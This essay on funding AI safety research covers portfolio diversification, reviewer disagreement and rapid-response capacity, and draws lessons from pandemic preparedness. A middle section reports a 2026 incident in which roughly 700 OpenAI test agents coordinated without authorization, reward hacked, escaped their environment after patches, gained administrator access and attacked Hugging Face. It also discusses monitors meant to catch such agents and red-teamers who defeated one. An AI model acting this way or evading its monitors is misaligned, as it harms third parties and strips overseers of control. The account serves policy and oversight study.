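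Before language models dominated the field, Victoria Krakovna argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that research teams should start from different assumptions. Nobody knew how advanced AI would work, so she wanted enough variety that at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. One was about how closely future AI would resemble current systems. Researchers who expected a close resemblance ran experiments, and the others did more theory. Teams could also differ on whether to write down what an AI should value or have it learn this from data, and on whether advanced AI would be one unified agent or many separate parts.

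On this view, a project can be worth funding because it covers a reasonable assumption that everyone else has left out, even if most experts doubt it. Krakovna cited MIRI, a research institute whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions included AI built from many parts and less popular ways of training agents, but not a system that learns mostly by predicting text. Krakovna wanted researchers to look out for unknown unknowns, but a portfolio that covers every assumption on a list can still miss those that nobody listed.

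Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a portfolio organized around a different uncertainty, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are close to sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but enough focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem has no solution and nobody should build very advanced AI.

Anthropic planned to develop better methods for making AI safe and for measuring how safe it is. Safety methods matter most in the intermediate scenarios. Measurement is useful in all of them, because it could either confirm that a system is safe or provide evidence for stopping. That makes it the closer match to project C. Measurement could also help show which scenario we are in, although Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists.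 *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned, but by Anthropic's own reasoning this can't rule out the pessimistic scenarios.

Anthropic's whole portfolio depends on access to the most capable models. The company argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. It therefore has to keep up with its competitors to do its research. In a pessimistic scenario, it would also have to argue against building its own products. *What could be more topical on the EAF* doubts that Anthropic is acting as if that scenario might be real, because its leaders have publicly said they are very optimistic that AI can be controlled. Whether or not this is fair, a funder who wants protection in the pessimistic scenarios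 has a reason to fund people whose income doesn't depend on selling AI.

Researchers outside the laboratories can lose access too. When the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it disrupted the work of any foreign team that needed those models, whatever its subject. A funder with ten such grants was less diversified than the project titles suggested, because the suspension affected all ten.

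Projects can also share an assumption about when AI will transform society. Coefficient Giving has one team that works out what to do if this happens within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across early and late dates. This way, at least one team has planned for an early date, and most of the foundation's work may still be useful if that date is wrong. But all these teams have the same leadership and rely largely on the same donor.

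### When most of the money comes from one place

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in the foundation and its main donor, Good Ventures. If they misjudge something, the field may have nobody else to correct the mistake. For example, the foundation says it was slow to act on the idea that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive. It was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some of this work.

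Some funding gaps come from the donor's preferences. Good Ventures turns down some projects that the foundation considers outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for it. The source of money also affects policy work directly, since a group trying to persuade European officials benefits from European funders.

Many organizations want no single donor to provide more than half of their budget. If Good Ventures has reached that limit with a group, another dollar from outside can let it give another dollar too. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving says the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors when it wrote this, and the matched dollar isn't a pure gain if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something nearly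 as good. But the basic reasoning is sound, because a new donor can pay for things that the main one can't or won't.

A dominant funder can also seek out people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation supports experts who disagree with it and with each other. It funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models make biological attacks easier, and it gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. This is probably the best one organization can do about its own blind spots, but it still has to notice dissenters and consider their work good enough to fund.

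### Can experts tell which proposal is better?

If reviewers could reliably pick the best proposals, a funder would have less need to spread its money. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far researchers agree. An AI model wrote 135 safety research proposals, and the study recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

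Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 49% after discussion, and reached 68% only when the researcher also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs.

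The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did about as well as chance. One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the paired proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time.

The 77% applies only to pairs where somebody already saw a clear difference. Most funding decisions are closer than that, so the 53% is more relevant to them. The reviewers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A foundation that spends weeks on a grant might do better, but some disagreements would remain. In 17% of disagreements, one person had misread the text, which more time would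 probably fix. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable.

Reviewers who agree may also be wrong. No one has carried out the 135 projects to see which were useful, so a lone dissenter may have judged better than everyone else. The results are a reason not to let one reviewer decide and to treat small differences in score as noise. Krakovna suggested that funders could reject weak proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. Little would be lost if reviewers can't rank the remaining proposals anyway, and the lottery would fund some projects that a committee with similar tastes would always reject.

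AI does much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions. The best model, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. A funder could therefore leave many parallel attempts at one problem to AI, but shouldn't yet rely on it to decide how much money each problem gets.

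### The case for a few large bets

Everything so far assumes that a small grant achieves something. The best split gives project B only $7 million, which would be wasted if B needed a $30 million laboratory before work could start. If the square-root rule applies above the minimum useful grant, the funder should drop B once its minimum exceeds about $27 million, and divide the money between A and C. The expected value then falls only from 8.1 to 7.8.

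Some work has increasing returns, where doubling the money more than doubles the benefit. This can happen when a team needs enough people to cover several specialties, or enough computing power to test a method at a realistic scale. If benefit grew with the square of a project's share of the money, splitting the money equally between A and B would have an expected value of 2.1, compared with 6.2 for putting everything into A. The funder should then choose one project, even though the future is just as uncertain.

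Coefficient Giving is also short of staff, and assessing one grant of $20 million may take it far less work than assessing 20 grants of $1 million. Most of the foundation's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it says it wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is large for a new organization, but it is less than a sixth of what the foundation expects to commit to AI safety this year. A grant can therefore be a modest bet for the funder even when it is a concentrated one for its recipients.

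People are harder to divide than money. A researcher who spends one day a week on each of five subjects may never become good at any of them, so a field usually gets variety by having different people specialize. Each person should consider comparative advantage, which means choosing the work where they have the greatest edge over others who could do it. For example, a laboratory's staff may be better than outsiders at both writing general safety tests and studying unreleased models. Outsiders can still write the tests, but they usually can't study the models, so the staff should probably concentrate on the models.

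Large bets are risky when conviction comes from a few people with similar views. The TASTE results give some reason to distrust confidence that rests on reading a proposal, but they bear less on confidence that comes from watching a team work for several years. Nelson's reasoning suggests spreading money in the early, cheap stage and concentrating it once results come in. The chemical company DuPont did this in the 1930s, when it made 81 related compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five into further experiments. Funders have less reason to narrow the field quickly where early results reveal little, as with methods meant for future AI.

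### Why a small donor should look at the whole field

The value of a donation depends on how it changes the total funding for each project. A donor with $1 million would therefore be wrong to copy the best split from the example, giving $580,000 to project A, $70,000 to B and $350,000 to C, unless the rest of the field already had the same balance.

Suppose other funders already spend $100 million, with 80% going to A, 5% to B and 15% to C. Under the square-root rule, another $1 million adds about 0.035 to the expected benefit if it all goes to A, 0.047 if it goes to B and 0.061 if it goes to C. Project A still has the highest expected value as a whole, but an extra dollar adds the least there. Dividing the $1 million according to the best split would add 0.045, about a quarter less than giving it all to C. The donor should therefore fund only C, which makes the field's overall portfolio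 more balanced.

The donor may feel uneasy about this, since the whole donation would achieve nothing if the one project failed. But the combined efforts of all funders protect the public, and one donor's results matter only as part of that total. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who chooses a neglected subject that probably won't work out.

Filling a gap requires knowing what other donors are doing, because many may notice the same gap and overfill it. In the example, after C has received about $9 million more, the next dollar does as much good in B. Small donors rarely see one another's plans in time, and Coefficient Giving offers tailored advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year. A smaller donor can give through a pooled fund whose managers track the field, preferably one that makes its decisions independently of the largest funder. Donors with unusual knowledge of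 a person or subject may do better by using it to find a good project that no large foundation has noticed.

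## What does it take to respond quickly to something nobody planned for?

Spreading money over listed scenarios gives little protection against an unlisted one, so a funder may also want rapid-response capacity. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and makes its own grants, argues that this kind of work helps against many threats at once. It also describes the work as neglected, because most funders concentrate on preventing the release of dangerous systems.

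A quick response requires someone to detect the problem and someone with the authority to decide what to do about it. It also takes uncommitted money, skilled people who can leave their current work, and access to the systems and records involved. Having plenty of one rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, a foundation with $50 million in reserve can't investigate a model if the developer won't give it access.

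Computer security teams plan for emergencies in four phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterward. According to the abstract of a talk at an event held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, organizations are deploying AI faster than they are updating these plans. AI adds to the preparation, which now includes tasks such as keeping an inventory of models and logging the prompts they receive. Without those logs, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened, even if they start immediately.

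### How much a delay costs

In the invented example, putting all $100 million into project A has an expected value of 6.2. Suppose the funder holds the money in reserve instead, and can design a response worth 10 to whatever happens. The response loses half its value every 30 days, so after t days it is worth:

10 × 0.5^(t/30)

A response that takes 12 days keeps 76% of its value, and one that takes 180 days keeps less than 2%. Holding the reserve is better than funding project A only if it takes less than about 21 days to notice the event, decide, find people and start work. A foundation that approves grants in 12 days but hears about the problem two weeks late would take at least 26 days, which is too long.

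The limit is always about 69% of the time the response takes to lose half its value. If the value halves in a year, the limit is about eight months, and if it halves in 12 hours, the limit is about eight hours. A funder should therefore estimate how quickly a response would lose its value before deciding how much to hold back.

A funder can also hold back only part of the money. The last column below uses the square-root rule for diminishing returns and treats the response as a separate project alongside A.

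| Time until response | Value kept | Value of the response | Best share of budget to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 95% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 12 days | 76% | 7.6 | 60% |
| 30 days | 50% | 5.0 | 39% |
| 60 days | 25% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 0.2 | Less than 0.1% |

In the example, cutting the response time from 60 days to 12 triples what a given reserve achieves, while doubling the reserve adds only about 40%. The example's reserve shares are too high for most funders because it assumes there will always be something worth responding to.

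### The Hugging Face incident

Delays of this kind mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and intruded on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorized communication and internet access by an agent |
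| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected service offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents intrude on Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent system |
| July 19 | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
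| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 29 | OpenAI agrees terms with outside investigators |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI had its first sign of trouble about six weeks before the intrusion and a specific alert two weeks before it. The weak point was its response to these warnings. The staff who handled the alert in June decided the behavior wasn't serious enough to interrupt a test. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not realize how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

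Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI detected the behavior. The criticism is fair to the company as a whole, but less fair to the staff on call in June. They had no agreed rule for this sort of behavior, and nobody had yet seen it lead to an attack on another company.

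The July 5 response was fast but didn't solve the problem. OpenAI took the service offline the same day and had fixes in place by July 6. The fixes closed particular security holes, but the agents still had tasks they couldn't complete honestly, and by July 8 they had found another way out. AI researchers were already familiar with this sort of reward hacking. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the attack primarily as a security issue.

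Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies needed three more days, and a comparison of the stolen credentials each had found, to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

However, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Developers can't lift their restrictions for everyone who claims to be the victim of an attack, since an attacker could claim the same. Developers could instead verify likely defenders beforehand and give them access for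 emergencies.

### How OpenAI changed its response

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in a test or in training that rewards them for success.

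The software now pages researchers and security engineers when it finds dangerous behavior. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued unless responders had a reason to stop it. If responders had followed the new rule on July 19, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, five hours earlier than they did. In those five hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

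The rule applies only to alerts rated severe, and the June alert might not have been. In its technical report, OpenAI promises clearer criteria for severity, covering behavior such as unauthorized coordination between agents. It also says it will decide which teams have to respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Eventually, it wants the most severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

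OpenAI also needs to know where all its models are running. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. An up-to-date inventory can prevent this sort of delay.

### What the outside investigators could see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a proposal on July 28 for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like this. The next day, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

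They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with most of the messages the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, and although OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

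The investigation covered only seven questions about the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13, including one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

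Voluntary access produced results quickly. The investigators' report appeared 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. It corrected earlier accounts, which had suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, when about 700 had taken part (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). A regulator might have taken longer to start but could have asked about OpenAI's own conduct.

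Both approaches depend on learning that an incident has happened. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that laboratories may not report every incident they find, and cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Companies could agree to the terms of these investigations before an incident, when they don't yet know which questions will be embarrassing.

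The investigators could start quickly because they already did similar work. METR had published its evaluation of one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26. In March, a METR staff member had finished three weeks of testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. METR also already had a policy for protecting confidential information, and had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

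Working quickly made the analysis less accurate. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain. The investigators believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people could not have analyzed this much material in the time available.

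### Claude Mythos and the problem of too many responders

A different weakness, poor coordination, appeared earlier in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. The model can break into computer networks faster and more reliably than most human specialists. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), dozens of AI safety and governance organizations each followed the news, decided whether to get involved and prepared a response on their own. They duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted one another in public.

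These organizations had staff and knew what had happened, but no one had arranged who would do what. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs standing groups in which about 130 organizations share information and plan joint responses. Future Matters took over two of the international groups from organizations that couldn't keep them going.

The grant comes to about $2,300 per organization, so it could pay for itself by saving each organization roughly a week of one person's work. But the only account of the duplicated work comes from the funder that paid to fix it, and the grant is too recent to have a track record.

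Coordination can also go too far. If 130 organizations agree on a wrong interpretation of an event, nobody may be left to correct it. Sharing facts and dividing up tasks carries less risk than agreeing on a common message. Some duplication is also useful, such as having two teams check the same claim independently.

### Faster grants

Coefficient Giving has tried to approve grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the foundation has shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

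The invented example has a 21-day limit, so a 12-day approval leaves about nine days to notice the problem and start work. A new institute would need much longer just to hire people. The foundation chose the 12-day approval as an example of its speed, so other grants may well take longer.

Fast Grants was faster still. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020, and it offered researchers working on COVID-19 a decision within 48 hours. It made more than 260 grants that year from a fund of over $50 million. One grant supported SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale that US regulators authorized in August 2020. In a later survey by the organizers, 64% of the recipients who answered said their project would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have some reason to overstate how much a grant helped, but even half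 that share would be a good result.

Fast Grants had the advantage that thousands of trained scientists already had laboratories and wanted to switch to COVID-19, so often all they needed was money. People are scarcer in AI safety, so quick funding does the most good when it goes to an existing team.

Relying on fewer reviewers also raises the risk that misreadings like those in the TASTE study will go unnoticed. A funder could let one person approve enough money for the first month, then have others review the work before committing the rest. This limits the loss from a bad decision without delaying the start.

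### A registry of response plans

Faster decisions help less if each organization has to guess what the others will do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. AI laboratories, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan for each scenario, saying what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and exercises and real incidents would lead to revisions.

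Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players could avoid a climate catastrophe only if together they contributed enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they wanted to avoid the catastrophe. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the other players would do. The registry would address that doubt, but companies would still disagree about how dangerous a given model was.

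Companies may also file plans that they don't carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and having companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when a trigger in their plan occurs. Companies have reasons to resist detailed plans, because vague ones leave them freer to bargain with regulators and react to competitors. A minimal version would need only some scenarios, regular exercises, a few willing participants and a body to review the plans. It could start in one country or among a few laboratories.

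In July 2026, such plans might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery of the connection. If every laboratory had agreed to check its own agents whenever a company reported an attack by an unidentified AI, OpenAI would have had a reason to search its records on July 16. But somebody would have needed to think of that scenario, and Mengesha recognizes that the library could be too narrow. It could also be too broad for anyone to prepare properly, and participants might mistake a filed plan for the ability to carry it out.

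Plans for tasks that recur across emergencies would cover more surprises than plans for particular scenarios. Stopping a run, preserving records, finding every copy of a model, warning another company and admitting outside investigators were all necessary in July and would be in many other emergencies. A registry could list who does each task and how long it took in the last exercise.

### What readiness costs

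Standby staff are expensive. Suppose a team of ten costs $3 million a year and a suitable emergency occurs once every two years. If the team only waits for emergencies, each one costs $6 million before any work starts. If its members do ordinary research and give up a tenth of their time for exercises and interruptions, each emergency costs $600,000. METR works much like this, and medical trials that doctors keep ready for a pandemic follow the same principle. The drawback is that the team's other work has to wait during an emergency, so its funder and managers should agree in advance that the team may drop it.

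Readiness also fades. Mengesha warns that without continuous funding, a monitoring system decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Skills probably fade too, particularly when the models change every few months. Exercises help reveal this decline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025 about losing control of an AI at a leading laboratory. They showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The Hugging Face incident happened a year later, so finding a weakness in an exercise is of little use unless someone has the money and authority to fix it.

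False alarms are likely to outnumber real emergencies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who have investigated worrying behavior by AI models have mostly found harmless explanations. It calls for better ways to establish why a model did something. Until those exist, responders can compare costs. If pausing a test costs $200,000 and an attack would cost $20 million, pausing is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack. By that measure, 98 false alarms out of 100 would be acceptable, but people who have responded to 98 false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

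Hasty decisions can cause further harm. In the first week after the attack, the public didn't know how many agents had taken part, and OpenAI hadn't yet understood why they did it. A law or a large research program based on those early accounts could have addressed the wrong problem. The best early actions are therefore those that are easy to undo, such as pausing a test, or that preserve information, such as copying records before anyone rebuilds the system. Decisions that are hard to reverse can usually wait for the results of the first investigation.

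Some events will happen too fast for people to respond. If a response loses half its value with every hour of delay, one that takes 30 minutes keeps 71% of its value, and one that takes five and a half hours, as OpenAI's did on July 19, keeps about 2%. If the value halves every minute, even a 30-minute response is useless, and only prevention or an automatic shutdown can help.

Automatic shutdown depends on reliable detection, which OpenAI may not have yet. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A laboratory also has to decide which systems it is willing to shut down by mistake. Wrongly stopping an internal test wastes some computing time and an afternoon of a researcher's work, but wrongly cutting off a model that hospitals or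 banks rely on could itself cause an emergency. Internal tests are therefore the best place to start using automatic shutdown.

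## When did preparing for one emergency help in another?

Transfer means using preparation made for one scenario when a different one occurs. Without it, general capacity is worth little, because a standby team can handle only the emergencies it trained for. AI safety is too young to have many examples. Public health and cryptography have longer records, and recent surprises in both fields tested preparations people had made for something else.

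### How to judge a case

To judge a case, we can ask what people prepared and for which scenario, what happened instead, which parts of the preparation they used, and what would have happened without it. The last question is the hardest, because people who used an old plan might have improvised something just as good within a week.

We can't rerun an emergency without the preparation, but we can roughly estimate how much the preparation helped. We can look at people who faced the same emergency unprepared, look at an earlier emergency that caught everyone unready, or estimate how long it would have taken to start from nothing.

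During the 2009 influenza pandemic, British funders rushed money to new studies, but *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) reports that some finished too late to have much early effect on patient care. A telephone survey already funded in 2008 came out within weeks of the first two British cases. The comparison overstates the value of preparation, since a telephone survey is quicker than a study of hospital patients. But every new study had to wait for a call for proposals, an assessment and ethical approval, all of which could have happened earlier.

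The fact that people used a preparation doesn't show that it did much good. Preparing may also have been sensible even if it didn't help in a different emergency, just as fire insurance is worth having even though it pays nothing after a flood.

### Dormant influenza studies

After the 2009 influenza pandemic, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a British government funder, tried to finish the slow steps of setting up studies before the next pandemic. In 2012 it paid for a set of studies whose teams obtained permissions, arranged how they would collect data, and ran pilots where they could. The studies would then stay dormant until a new influenza pandemic began. In 2018 the teams were asked to adapt them to other new infections as well.

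A coronavirus caused the next pandemic. *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the teams had adapted and activated eight of the nine studies early in the COVID-19 pandemic, though one was still waiting for new permissions. Some needed almost no change. The telephone survey of public attitudes and behavior was the first to start, and a study of infections in pregnancy only had to record a different virus. Others needed more work. A study of how emergency departments should decide which patients to admit grew to include ambulance services, and a computer model of influenza became a tool for predicting demand for intensive care.

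The ninth study was meant to measure how many people had caught the virus, using blood samples from the Health Survey for England. The survey canceled its fieldwork because of social distancing, so the study never started. Simpson and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that the study depended on the survey continuing through a pandemic. An influenza pandemic that led to social distancing would also have stopped the study, so the failure was unrelated to the difference between influenza and a coronavirus.

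Keeping the studies ready took constant effort. Hospital research offices regularly tried to close them because the offices had no category for a study waiting for an emergency. Doctors moved away from the record software that one study used, and households gave up the landlines that telephone surveys relied on. One drug trial team practiced activating its study and learned that it needed deputies for key staff, including the chief investigator.

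The people who judged the program a success were running it, and they wrote before most of the studies had produced results. Their count of nine includes a research protocol they had left out of their 2019 list. Without it, seven of eight studies transferred, which is nearly the same rate. These figures are good evidence that people used the preparation, but they provide little evidence of how much it helped patients.

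### The steroid trial and the ISARIC protocol

The drug trial offers better evidence of benefit. Corticosteroids are cheap drugs that calm the immune system. Doctors gave them to many severely ill patients in 2009, and observational studies later found more deaths among the patients who received them. But doctors may have chosen the sickest patients for treatment, so nobody could tell whether the drugs caused the extra deaths. The dormant trial, ASAP, was designed to find out by randomly assigning patients at more than 40 hospitals to either a low dose of the steroid dexamethasone or a placebo. The team planned to recruit 2,200 people during the first wave of a pandemic and have results before the second.

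In 2020 ASAP became one arm of RECOVERY, a much larger British trial that tested several existing drugs against COVID-19. RECOVERY recruited its first patient within two weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic on March 11. Results released in June showed that 29% of ventilated patients who received dexamethasone had died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who received usual care. The benefit was smaller for patients who needed only oxygen, and patients who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator did not benefit. The National Health Service adopted the drug that month.

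RECOVERY might well have tested a steroid even without ASAP, but ASAP probably saved time, because its team had already chosen a drug and dose and recruited hospitals. COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day worldwide, so learning about an effective drug even a few weeks sooner would have been valuable.

Britain's existing research networks may have helped RECOVERY more than ASAP did. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* gives much of the credit to these networks, which Britain had built up under a strategy adopted in 2006 and which allowed the trial to run across 176 NHS hospital trusts. The networks were not built for a pandemic, but because they ran ordinary medical research, their staff, contracts and data systems were already working when the emergency began.

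ISARIC, an international network for research on emerging infections, had a protocol for how hospitals should collect standard data and samples from patients with any severe new infection. Because the protocol did not name a disease, it needed little adaptation for COVID-19. By March 31, 2020, British researchers had used it to enroll more than 3,250 people with the disease, and their data went to the government's scientific advisers.

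Existing research centers also changed direction quickly. According to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, one in Glasgow sequenced the virus from Scotland's first confirmed case within 48 hours.

But moving people to a new emergency takes them away from other work. On March 16, 2020, the British government told NIHR-funded staff to prioritize national COVID-19 studies, and the research network stopped setting up sites for other studies. *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* counts 95 priority projects. Patients who might have joined new trials for other diseases had to wait. A full account of the benefits of transfer would subtract that loss.

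### Research on MERS and the spike protein

Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape as they enter. *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* explains that antibodies that recognize the first shape can block the virus, but that it is probably too late once the spike has reached its second shape. A vaccine therefore works best if it shows the immune system the first shape, but the spike is unstable and tends to change.

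Before 2020, researchers studying two other coronaviruses had found a way to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. The viruses were HKU1, which usually causes colds, and MERS, a much deadlier one that passes from camels to people. In both, the researchers replaced two neighboring amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. The matching positions in the virus that causes COVID-19 are 986 and 987, so vaccine designers could make the same change without repeating years of work.

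Every COVID-19 vaccine in the US used this change, according to *High-throughput identification of prefusion-stabilizing mutations in SARS-CoV-2 spike*. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine partly shows what would have happened without it. *Stabilizing Prefusion SARS-CoV-2 Spike by Destabilizing the Postfusion Conformation* notes that this vaccine used the natural spike and still won approval in many countries. The earlier research therefore probably made vaccines better and quicker to design, but the world would have had some vaccines anyway.

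The research has done less for its original purpose. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* counts 2,627 confirmed cases of MERS and 947 deaths since 2012, and reports that no approved vaccine is available yet. A funder reviewing this research in 2019 might have called it a disappointment, but it later proved useful against a different virus in the same family. Similarly, work on dengue and yellow fever, which are in the same family as Zika, sped up the search for a Zika vaccine, according to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*.

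### The wrong pandemic

Britain's fear of influenza also produced one of the best-known examples of poor transfer. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024) examined how prepared Britain had been. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). Many people had assumed Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

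The dormant studies did better than the government's plans, although both started from the same feared disease. One reason is that most of the studies described how to learn something, such as which patients were getting worse or whether a drug worked, and these questions come up with any new respiratory disease. The 2011 national strategy relied on beliefs about what the disease would be like. It concentrated on coping with a pandemic that nobody could stop, and gave officials little help in deciding whether to suppress a virus with mass testing, quarantine or lockdowns. The studies were also formally widened in 2018, while the plans stayed focused on influenza.

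The Inquiry concluded that better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The Inquiry was comparing the influenza plan with a better one, so its conclusion doesn't show that Britain would have done better with no plan, although the plan could have done harm by making officials feel safe.

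The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made ten recommendations, including a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body responsible for preparedness. The exercises would better test whether preparing for one emergency helps in another if outsiders sometimes chose the disease, because planners who design their own exercises are likely to pick an emergency that suits their plan.

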